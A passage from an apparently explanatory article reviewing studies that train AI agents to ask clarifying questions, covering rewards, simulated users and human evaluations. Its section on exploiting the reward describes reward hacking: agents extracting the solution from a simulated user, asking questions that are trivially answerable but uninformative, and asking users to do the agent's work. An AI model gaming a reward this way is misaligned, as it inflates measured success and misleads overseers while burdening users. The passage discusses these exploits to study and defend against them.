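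These results come from a small, old model, and prompts can work much better with newer ones. In the experiment described earlier, Trinh and colleagues raised Codex's success rate by ordering it to ask, a larger gain than any of these training methods produced, though only on tasks where it always needed to ask. The prompted model in the study by Wu and colleagues also asked when it didn't need to. Prompting seems good at making a capable model ask more, but training may be more useful for teaching it when not to ask.

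Software around the model can also remove needless questions. *CONTRA*, which tests whether different answers would change the program, helped four coding agents choose better questions without training any of them. Its plugin for Claude Code shows developers the open choices and the alternatives for each. Training and filtering could work together, since a model that has learned to ask good questions would give the filter fewer bad ones to remove.

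### How a model can exploit the reward

A simulated user often has information that a real user would lack. Suppose it has the solution to the task and will give it to any agent that asks. In the first example, an agent that asks for the solution always succeeds, so with a penalty of 0.1 for asking, it earns 0.9 on both tasks. A proper question about the unclear task earns 0.7. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because it lowers both rewards equally and asking for the solution still earns 0.2 more.

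The simplest safeguard is to keep the solution from the simulated user. In *STaR-GATE*, the model playing the user sees the user's profile but not the ideal reply. Sun and colleagues give their simulated user the full request and penalise the agent for asking about details that aren't in that request. An agent that asks which function to change loses 0.5 if the full request doesn't name one. Without this penalty, the agent increasingly asked users to do its work, a milder version of asking for the solution.

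Zhang and colleagues had to give their simulated user the answer so it could work out which meaning the person had in mind. In their tests, they discarded any reply that contained the answer word for word, but a reply could still hint at it. On trivia questions with only one correct answer, asking raised Llama 2's score from 25 to 38. The researchers take this to mean that clarifying questions help models find answers in general, but the simulated user's replies may instead have revealed something about the answer. Researchers could test this by withholding the answer from the simulated user when there is nothing to clarify.

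A model can also exploit rules about what counts as a good question. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe several ways this could happen with CLARITI:

- If a report says that a build failed with exit code 1, the model can ask which exit code the build returned. The user can certainly answer, but the agent learns nothing.
- The model can ask for the software version in every report, whether or not it matters.
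- It can ask about internal details that sound relevant but that no user can observe.

As a safeguard, the researchers applied the four scores in order. A set of questions that failed one check earned nothing and didn't reach the next, so the model couldn't compensate for repeating the report by asking questions that were easy to answer. Early in training, most sets failed the first check. The researchers also used different language models as judges in training and testing, so that CLARITI couldn't succeed just by learning the training judge's quirks. However, GPT-5 wrote the incomplete reports, played the user and judged the questions in the tests, so any quirks of GPT-5 could affect all three.

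The other rewards have gaps too. Under the rules in Sun and colleagues, "Tell me everything you know about the task" would probably count as one low-effort question because the full request contains the answer, even though a real user would have to write the whole instruction again. The formula also keeps each attempt's score between 0 and 1, so bad questions can't lower the score of an attempt that has already failed. In *CollabLLM*, the length penalty stops growing once it reaches 1, and the engagement rating could reward a model for asking pleasant questions that the task doesn't need.

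Developers could look for these problems by reading the questions that earned the highest rewards. They could also replace the simulated user with one that has no access to the solution. If success then falls sharply, the agent was probably relying on the user's knowledge of the solution.

### New tasks, real users and stronger models

Some of what models learn carries over to new tasks. Wu and colleagues tested a model they had trained to help with coding on the same kind of reading questions that Chen and colleagues used. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If 12% of the questions are ambiguous, about four in five of its requests for clarification were unnecessary. That share was about the same before training, but the trained model asked far more often, so its users would have had to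 answer many more unnecessary questions.

Sun and colleagues trained their coding agent only to locate the functions that needed changing, then tested it on complete repairs. On 100 vague requests, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and it asked 1.8 questions per task instead of 0.1. On precise requests, its success rate fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%. A developer whose users usually write precise requests might therefore gain nothing from this training.

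Changing the simulated user had mixed effects. *STaR-GATE*'s win rate fell from 72% to 65% when a different model played the user, and peaked at 62% with another. Sun and colleagues trained with GPT-5 Nano as the user and then tried four other OpenAI models. The agent found functions about equally well with all of them, but the share of low-effort sessions varied from 75% to 89%. These models, all from one company, may behave more like each other than like people.

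Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience to work on 100 coding tasks with GPT-5, the original Seed-OSS or the trained version. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents. People thought the number of questions was about right in 79% of its sessions, and they more often said the other two asked too few. They rated the trained agent 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the original and 3.79 for GPT-5.

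The trained agent's questions didn't lead to many more solved problems. It solved 71%, compared with 70% for the original agent and 85% for GPT-5. Participants also found that it asked more high-effort questions than the other two, although training had penalised these. The simulated user's ratings of difficulty evidently didn't match people's. Some participants complained that the questions were generic or that the agent kept asking for details they didn't have.

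The participants weren't typical users either. They hadn't written the bug reports, and they could see the full description and a correct fix while they answered. They didn't have to remember what they wanted or decide it on the spot, so their answers were probably better than those an agent would get in practice. Neither this study nor the one by Wu and colleagues tested people who were busy with something else when they were asked.

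It is unclear how much a stronger model would gain. The models in these studies had between 2 and 36 billion parameters, and most were weak by the standards of their time. Chen and colleagues tested their method on three starting models, using 50 training conversations. Compared with imitation, it improved the choice between asking and answering by 5 points for the weakest model, 18 for a stronger one, and 13 for a version of the stronger model that already had preference training. Results from three small models can't establish whether the benefit would grow or shrink in a much larger one.

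Capable models probably have less to learn about what to ask. CLARITI could find obvious gaps in a report, but it was less reliable than GPT-5 at connecting a symptom to the code that caused it. But capable models may still have a lot to learn about when to ask, since GPT-5 asked too little in one of these studies and too much in another. To measure what training adds, developers could train a current model with a reward like the one in Sun and colleagues and compare it with the same model given a carefully written prompt. The comparison would need clear and unclear tasks in realistic proportions, and people answering questions about their own work.
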